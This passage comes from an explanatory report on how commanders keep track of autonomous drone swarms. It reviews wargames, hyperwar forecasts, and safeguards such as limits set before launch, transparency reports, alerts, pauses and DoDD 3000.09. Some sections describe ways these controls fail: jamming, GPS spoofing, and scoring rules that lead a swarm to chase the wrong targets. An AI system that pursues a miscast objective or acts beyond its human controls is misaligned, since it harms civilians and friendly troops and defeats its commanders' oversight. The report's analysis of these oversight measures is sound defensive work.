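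| Submarine campaign | Tries to keep civilian ships in port; an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks | Send aircraft and other forces to hunt submarines |
| First deaths | Shoots down uncrewed aircraft | Sink a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard |
| Missile attack | Fires missiles at both fleets and declares victory | Suffer damage and casualties, then withdraw |

The game ended there, but the U.S. side said it would otherwise have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

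RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The U.S. players could see the lone destroyer on their map but could not work out what it was for. 2nd Brigade has the same problem when eight drones turn north. China may also have thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft because nobody would die, but those attacks brought in the forces that sank its submarine.

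RAND also compared how the two sides mixed people and machines. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people and put mostly machines in danger. This makes escalation less likely, because people have time to think and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. China relied on AI for decisions while its crews were at risk. But the more cautious American and Japanese arrangement let China take the initiative while they reacted. A commander who knows this may be tempted to give up some human control to avoid falling behind.

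The game is weak evidence about how real machines would behave. Its AI systems were imaginary, so their moves reflected what people expected AI to do. Different players might have avoided the missile attack. RAND called the work exploratory and asked for more games. War on the Rocks notes that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming but would be unacceptable in other sciences.

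A more controlled study found no significant effect. For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led an imaginary nuclear-armed country whose ally was under threat from a rival. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic sanctions.

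CSIS argues that claims about flash wars have come from literature reviews and illustrative games that never tested them. That criticism fairly describes RAND's game, but the CSIS study tested a different claim, that experienced people plan differently when they know how much AI a rival has. The rival's moves followed a script, and no machines reacted to each other at high speed. With about 15 players in each group, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect. For example, if nine of 15 players chose an option in one group and 12 of 15 in the other, chance could easily explain the difference.

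The CSIS players worried that an automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparation to attack. CSIS considers this unlikely because crises and wars are rare, so software that learned from past events would usually predict something more ordinary. But designers who consider a missed attack much worse than a false alarm may set the system to raise an alarm even when an attack is improbable.

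### Automatic defenses

Some weapons can already fire without a person approving each shot. Since at least the 1980s, warships and missile-defense batteries have had automatic modes in which a computer detects incoming weapons and fires at them, because a person may not have time to respond. A missile that comes over the horizon 24 kilometers from a ship arrives in 80 seconds at 300 meters per second and in about 27 seconds at 900. A rocket fired at a tank may arrive in less than a second, so some armored vehicles have systems that intercept rockets automatically.

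*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) illustrates the problem with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that is a Navy ship's last defense. As attacks speed up, people can have too little time to respond, and requiring a person to approve each shot becomes a liability.

A ship's crew can follow the Phalanx much more easily than a brigade can follow a swarm, because the gun only protects one ship against things flying toward it, in engagements that last seconds. The captain needs to know whether the gun is in automatic mode, how much ammunition it has and where friendly aircraft are, but doesn't need to see each adjustment of its aim. The gun is also fixed to the ship, so it can't move away in search of other targets, and the crew can switch it off without using a radio that the enemy might jam.

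Limiting a system to a narrow task does not guarantee safety, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Scharre points out that many countries have had automatic defenses for decades but have rarely used the automatic modes in war, so the systems' long service is weaker evidence of reliability than it might seem. It does show that armed forces will let a machine decide when the alternative is losing a ship.

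A swarm searching a wood for an hour is harder to follow than the Phalanx because it covers a large area, chooses where to go and may meet civilians, friendly patrols and surrendering enemy soldiers. The commander would learn very little from knowing only that it is switched on.

### Will war outrun human thought?

Some writers expect machine control to spread from these narrow tasks to most of war. In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, called this "hyperwar". They defined it by the OODA loop, a model of fighting in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to repeat the cycle faster than its enemy. In hyperwar, people make almost none of the decisions in the loop. They set broad goals, and machines make thousands of decisions to carry them out.

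Allen and Husain illustrate hyperwar with two fictional attacks on American destroyers. In the first, a cyberattack blinds the ship before a swarm arrives, and the crew react too slowly to save it. In the second, set on May 28, 2027, an AI system stops the cyberattack and the captain releases a defensive swarm with a sweep of the hand. Blue and red tracks vanish from the display within seconds as the drones destroy one another. The captain can watch the battle but does little to direct it. The display is more useful afterward, when it shows the damage to the ship and which sailors are hurt. Because both attacks are fictional, they illustrate how hyperwar might work but aren't evidence that it will happen.

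Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some Chinese military thinkers expected a similar turning point, a "singularity" after which human thought could not keep up with combat. Commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Much of the enthusiasm followed the AlphaGo program's victories over the world's best players of the board game Go. But both Go players can always see every stone, so the game lacks the hidden, false and late information that makes a COP hard to maintain.

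Kania thought, however, that full autonomy was not imminent. China's armed forces had reached no consensus on the subject. Their commanders prefer to keep authority at the top, and some use modern communications to bypass their subordinates and direct small units themselves. Such commanders might welcome AI as a way to depend less on junior officers, or they might refuse to give up control to it. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* describes Chinese theorists who expect the advantage to go to whichever side best combines human creativity with machine calculation.

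Lacey makes the strongest of these predictions in *Humanity's Last Order* (August 2026), arguing that AI will completely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country keeping people in or on the loop will lose. The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Lacey expects it by 2035 at the latest, while some heads of AI companies expect it much sooner. Lacey thinks commanders would still need a deep understanding of war.

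To show the direction of change, Lacey says that the Maven Smart System made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster. This helped U.S. forces plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But those gains came from people working with software, so they don't show that removing the people would have produced better results. The strike on the school in Minab is a reason to doubt that it would have.

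Sceptics answer that decisions take up only part of the time in a war. Suppose 2nd Brigade's river attack takes 24 hours: three to plan, and 21 to move troops, bring up fuel and build a bridge. Multiplying Lacey's two figures gives a fiftyfold improvement. If software sped up planning that much, planning would take less than four minutes, but the attack would still take just over 21 hours, a saving of 12 percent. Machine speed helps far more when deciding takes up most of the time. If a ship needs 20 seconds to stop a missile and spends 15 of them deciding, the same improvement cuts the total to about five seconds.

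Supply is another constraint. Allen and Husain expect logistics to become much simpler because autonomous machines need only energy and ammunition, not food or medical evacuation. But someone still has to deliver and load those supplies. If four soldiers each take five minutes to fit a battery and a warhead, they can launch at most 48 drones an hour, however quickly the software makes plans. Communications are also a constraint, because drones that lose contact with one another can't coordinate.

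The CSIS study also predicts that national leaders will look for ways to slow a crisis and keep the important decisions for themselves. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* adds that commanders need the creativity to find a practical solution as well as the ability to calculate one. Laird notes that many earlier predictions of revolutionary weapons failed, with nuclear weapons the main exception. That history supports caution, but it doesn't show whether AI will be another exception.

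Competition may still push armed forces to go faster than they would like. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. The answer depends on how much worse the decisions are. A force will soon run out of missiles if it instantly fires at every decoy, but it will lose its ships if it takes five minutes to identify each real incoming missile.

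The case for hyperwar is strongest for short fights between weapons already in place. For whole campaigns, the sceptics have the better argument. Even if AI comes to plan better than people, a better plan does not make trucks drive faster or bridges go up sooner. But a few fast fights can still decide a slow campaign. A commander could have days to prepare for a river crossing, yet learn about the battle for a wood only when the COP showed that it was already lost.

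### What has happened by late 2026

The fighting in Ukraine involves some of this autonomy, but people still direct most of the fighting. In June 2026, Hunder reported that pilots still flew most of the drones and that AI tools made recommendations to human commanders. Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, write that machines there increasingly carry out missions faster than humans can. Both descriptions can be true if a pilot flies a drone most of the way and software guides it for the last few seconds. Such a drone may hit its target without a link to its pilot, but it is much less autonomous than a swarm that chooses its own targets and revises its plan for an hour.

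Large autonomous swarms are still a forecast. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in September that both sides in Ukraine were racing to build them (Hauschild 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). He believes that defenders can stop 90 percent of today's drones but would have no defense against a swarm attacking as one. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the AI center at Ukraine's defense ministry, told Hunder that the war could become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, by which he meant a contest between networks that each oversee the whole battlefield and recommend what to do. Scharre has suggested that war might take several decades to outpace human control on a large scale.

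Autonomous machines can also improve the picture. In June 2026, an uncrewed American boat rescued two Army helicopter pilots who had crashed near Oman. Caine said sailors had used AI to turn large amounts of data from uncrewed craft into a clear picture of the sea. The pilots wanted the Navy to find them, though, while an enemy would have been hiding.

In April, Caine said that autonomous weapons would be an essential part of future American warfare, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). At an Air Force conference on September 16, he warned that U.S. forces must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems", with enemies jamming their signals and tracking their movements in real time, Harper reports. Caine offered this as a planning assumption, and some parts of it are more common today than others. Jamming and near-constant surveillance are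 already routine along much of the front in Ukraine. Drones that can finish an attack on their own are also in use there, but most drones still have a pilot.

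## Ways to keep commanders aware of what machines are doing

An order sent to 2nd Brigade's swarm after launch may arrive too late, or jamming may block it. The commander can influence the swarm most reliably before launch, while there is time to think and the radio link still works. Other remedies give the commander better information during the mission, slow the machines down, or prepare people for losing the display.

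### Limits set before launch

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, already requires them to complete an attack within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from its operator, which means it must stop if the enemy has jammed its link to the operator.

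Suppose the commander sends the 40 armed drones into the wood with four limits. Each drone stores them, and the staff enter them on the common operational picture (COP):

| Limit | Setting for this mission | On the COP | Similar control on a human unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A box 3 by 2 kilometers over the wood | An outline that other units stay out of | A boundary between units |
| Duration | 30 minutes from launch | A countdown beside the outline | The start and end times in an order |
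| Target type | Tanks only | A tank symbol beside the outline | Rules on what troops may attack |
| Number of attacks | Six | A counter, such as "2 of 6" | A ration of ammunition |

The limits help most when the drones stop transmitting. After three minutes, a drone that flies at 20 meters per second could be anywhere in a circle of about 41 square kilometers. If the limits hold, it is inside a box of 6 square kilometers. The staff also know when the mission will end and that the drones will attack six vehicles at most. Because the outline of the box remains correct even when every symbol inside it is out of date, the staff can tell the patrol heading for the wood to stay outside it.

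Human units treat their limits more flexibly than drones do. Troops normally coordinate with the neighboring unit before firing across a boundary, so a company commander who sees tanks about to overrun that unit can call it and then shoot. A drone turns back at the edge of its box regardless of what is on the other side. Tanks that start 1 kilometer inside the edge can escape in four minutes. Doubling the length and width of the box would make escape harder, but it would quadruple the area that patrols must avoid and the staff must check for civilians.

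The limits can also fail without any warning on the COP. If false GPS signals shift a drone's estimate of its position by a kilometer, the drone may attack well outside the box while its software records no violation. The target limit fails if the software misidentifies a target, as the Patriot computer did with the Tornado.

A limit on the number of attacks is hard to enforce when jamming splits the swarm. If the swarm has already made two of its six permitted attacks, each half could use the remaining four, bringing the total to ten. The commander could prevent this by letting only six drones attack, once each, but would then lose an attack whenever the enemy shot down one of those drones before it attacked. The case for setting limits in advance rests more on geometry and past accidents than on experiments, but such limits require few resources and keep working without a communications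 link.

### Machines that report plans, reasons and uncertainty

The outline on the COP doesn't explain why eight drones have just turned north. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what a machine should report to the person supervising it, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It has three levels, which follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

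| Level | What the machine reports | For the eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current action and plan | Following two tanks north |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints on it | These eight are closest and have enough battery |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | 70 percent chance of reaching the tanks before they leave the box |

Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted it would have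 been right 62.5 percent of the time.

Participants made better choices and trusted the software more when it explained more. Their workload and response times did not increase, whereas in earlier studies explanations had improved decisions but took more time and effort. However, the participants were comparing two plans that stayed the same while they read. A commander could not do this with a swarm that replans every half second, so the swarm would have to report only changes of purpose.

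Showing people a machine's reasoning can help them catch its mistakes, but too much detail can reduce the benefit. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy with a route-planning program that was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who saw the program's reasons performed better and accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none. A third group, which saw still more detail, performed worse than the second and accepted more bad suggestions.

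Explanations can save an operator time, but reading them also takes time. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to work out why a drone has changed course, but only five to read a reason. The explanation cuts the interaction time in the fan-out formula by ten seconds, so the operator can follow more drones. If the software sends a reason for every minor turn, reading them will use up the time saved. The OFFSET commanders needed something in between, such as a one-word status showing whether each drone was blocked or disabled.

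A machine's report can also be wrong. If the software mistakes a bus for a tank, its explanation for following the bus will still seem sensible. The software's confidence ratings therefore need checking against results from exercises. About 70 of every 100 identifications rated at 70 percent confidence should be correct. If only 40 are, showing the rating will mislead the commander more than showing no rating.

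### Showing age and confidence, and alerting by exception

A display can show how old its information is. The software might fade a symbol as its last report ages and draw a circle around it to show how far the object could have moved since. The staff could then distinguish a parked vehicle from one that has stopped reporting.

Confidence needs a separate mark because it can be high when the information is old. An analyst may have been certain that a building in Minab was part of a naval base, and it may have been, years earlier. A date beside the target would have given reviewers a reason to ask for a new image, though it would not have corrected the record. The main drawback is clutter. Hundreds of circles on the map may hide the roads from the commander, so staffs would probably want to show circles only for objects that affect a current decision.

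The software can also alert the commander only to events the commander has asked about. These are the commander's critical information requirements, written as conditions that software can check. In the river attack, it might raise an alert if a patrol comes within 500 meters of the box, if the tanks leave the box, or if fewer than ten drones remain.

Rare events make good alerts difficult. At two plans a second, the swarm makes 7,200 an hour. If one in 1,000 matters to the commander, about seven important changes happen each hour. Suppose the software catches 95 percent of them:

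| Minor changes wrongly flagged | Alerts per hour | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 51 percent |

A commander who gets 79 alerts an hour, or one every 46 seconds, will probably start to ignore them. Fourteen an hour is manageable, though half of those still waste the commander's time.

People may also take silence as good news, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. With a swarm, silence could mean that nothing important has happened or that the enemy has jammed the link. Each drone could send a short signal every five seconds to show that it is still in contact. Forty drones would then send eight messages a second, a tenth of the number needed to send every assignment. When several signals in a row fail to arrive, the display should mark the drone as out of contact and show how long it has been so.

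Operators who step in only for exceptions can still be slow to notice problems, as they were in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. Better alerts might shorten the delay, but alerts can't supply the background knowledge operators would have gained by watching.

### Pauses and tempo limits

A commander could also slow the machines to a pace people can follow. A pause makes the software wait at a chosen point, and a tempo limit caps how much it may do in a given time. Suppose the swarm could carry out its six attacks in one minute. If it waits two minutes after the second attack and again after the fourth, the mission takes five minutes, and the commander has two chances to check the results and stop the mission. But a tank driving at 15 kilometers per hour covers 500 meters during each pause.

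A pause is useful only if it is long enough for someone to learn something. Lacey cites reports that early in the Gaza war, an Israeli targeting system called Lavender found targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. That is rarely enough time to get a second source. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the technology may drive the decisions. If that happens, the procedure still includes an approval step, but it gives no one much control.

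A commander can leave defense against incoming weapons automatic and still require a pause before the swarm crosses a boundary, attacks a new type of target or chases a retreating enemy. Lacey's case against human control is strongest for defense, because the enemy may not pause and a two-minute wait during a missile attack could sink a ship. Waiting may let retreating tanks escape, but it doesn't leave anyone defenseless.

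One side's limit can sometimes slow both sides. In the earlier example, each side started with 20 drones and its software kept 10 percent more than the other side had. If 2nd Brigade's software needed an officer's approval to go above 30, the enemy's total would stop at 33, even though the enemy had no limit of its own. This works because both sides are only reacting to each other, so it would not stop an enemy who had already decided to attack.

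Pauses create other weaknesses. An enemy who learns the pattern can move during the wait or jam the link just before the swarm needs approval. Jamming would then either stop the drones or, if they are designed to carry on, leave them acting without approval. Officers may also approve out of habit after 50 uneventful pauses, so it would probably work better to pause only for serious decisions.

Pentagon leaders have recently favored speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares that "speed wins". He also accepts imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The memo is about how fast the department adopts AI, and a force could adopt weapons quickly and still build pauses into them. But officials under pressure to deliver may see each pause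 as a defect.

### Mission command applied to machines

Fixed limits keep the swarm from doing certain things but give it little guidance when the situation changes. Under mission command, commanders handle that problem with human subordinates by stating a purpose and leaving the method to them. The commander might likewise tell the swarm to keep the tanks away from 1st Brigade until dusk, and let it choose whether to attack them, block the road with wrecks, or follow them and report.

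Software needs the purpose in a form it can calculate with, and small differences in that form can change which targets it pursues. If it scores a point for every tank destroyed, it may chase two tanks that are fleeing south and ignore one that is driving north toward 1st Brigade. If it scores a point for every minute that no tank reaches the brigade, it will favor the tank heading north. Neither score covers what to do if the tank crews surrender, unless someone thought to include that.

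According to a 2020 Joint Staff paper, the method works among people because commanders and subordinates build trust over time, discuss the situation and share the reasons behind an order. The paper advises commanders to ask some subordinates how they interpret an intent before issuing it, because they may read it differently from how the commander meant it. It also suggests matching people's freedom to their ability and experience.

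Some of this carries over to machines. To check how the swarm would interpret an order, the staff could run it through 1,000 simulated missions and show the commander the ten strangest results. If the drones abandon the road in three of them, the commander can change the order before launch. Trust can likewise grow from a record of tests, but a software update may change how the machine behaves, whereas an officer's experience doesn't disappear overnight.

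The objection that machines don't grasp intent is strongest when an order no longer makes sense. A company commander who has talked with the brigade commander for months can recognize that the tanks no longer matter because the bridge is down. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for military and intelligence AI, defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's behavior to pursue given objectives. A system could fully meet that definition and still pursue an objective that its commander would already have dropped.

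People misread orders too, and software that interprets plain language may eventually misread them less often. But 40 drones running the same software may all misinterpret an intent in the same way, which four company commanders probably would not. For now, mission command for machines is defensible only in a narrow form, in which the commander gives the drones a purpose, firm limits, and a list of events that make them stop or request instructions.

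Commanders can also monitor machines more closely than people without some of the usual harm. The Joint Staff warns that extra reports and control measures can undermine subordinates' sense that they may act on their own, a concern that doesn't apply to drones. Close monitoring still takes up staff attention and radio capacity, which the enemy may be jamming.

### Training to fight without the network

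All of these remedies except the limits stored on the drones weaken when the link fails, so staffs need to practice working without it. Instructors can cut the network during an exercise, or do something harder to notice, such as freezing a few symbols or delaying every position by two minutes. They can then pause the exercise, as in Endsley's method, and ask the staff where the drones are and how old their information is. It would also be useful to score staffs on how long they take to notice a frozen picture.

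Advance limits make this training more realistic. A staff with a paper map can't follow 40 drones, but it can draw the box on an overlay and write the launch time beside it. After thirty minutes, plus a margin for slow clocks and faults, the staff can treat the area as clear of attacking drones. An officer who has never practiced this may keep waiting for the network even when it won't come back.

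The main drawback of practicing with paper maps is that it takes time away from the digital systems units also have to learn. There is little evidence on how much skill people lose. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act that would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential skills, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Training can help a staff notice sooner that information is missing, though it can't supply that information.

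### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an official explanation that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand. Choosing the box, the time limit and the targets for 2nd Brigade's swarm could therefore satisfy the rule even if no one watched the attacks.

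Allied standards are just as flexible. According to The Cove, the United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies what a commander has to know while the weapon is operating. The U.S. directive comes closest, because it requires controls that show clearly what the operator has to do and what the machine will do, and that give "transparent feedback on system status". Its policy section sets no limit on how old that feedback may be.

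Before the armed forces can use a weapon, they must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the way the system operates changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. Certain autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

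2nd Brigade's swarm would need both reviews because it picks its own targets when attacking. A weapon that engages only targets a person has selected would not need them, nor would a supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for "urgent military need". It is hard to judge how well the process works, because the department has said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

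The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, such as a reconnaissance swarm that finds tanks for the artillery. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should apply to any software that can select and engage targets without further human input, including programs that direct many weapons from a headquarters. That change would bring the reviews closer to where a commander is most likely to lose track of decisions, but the same few officials could have to review far more software.

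The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement that the department notify Congress of any waiver in writing within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline for the update was September 3, and an update may have changed the 2023 requirements described here.

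Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate committee's draft act would write the judgment rule into law. It would also require weapons to send adequate monitoring data to the people controlling them and keep records of how they selected targets. The data could help a commander during the mission, while the records would mostly help investigators afterward. The draft also provides for collecting reports of failures and near misses, which could show whether limits and alerts work in practice. Its passage was uncertain in the summer, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such rules.

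### Responsibility without awareness

KTVZ reports that the law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for minimizing civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. But this responsibility doesn't give them any information about what their machines are doing. If 2nd Brigade's swarm loses its link and attacks a friendly patrol, the commander is still responsible but may not learn of the attack until the survivors call. Critics made a similar point about human approval at the congressional hearing in September 2026.

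Responsibility can still improve awareness indirectly, because a commander who will have to answer for an attack has a reason to demand test results, firm limits and a working display beforehand. NSPM-11 comes closer to requiring awareness itself. It calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A drone swarm doesn't meet that definition while it is jammed. Before launch, the commander has to decide whether the limits on the drones are tight enough to accept that temporary loss of control, and can keep the swarm on the ground if they aren't.
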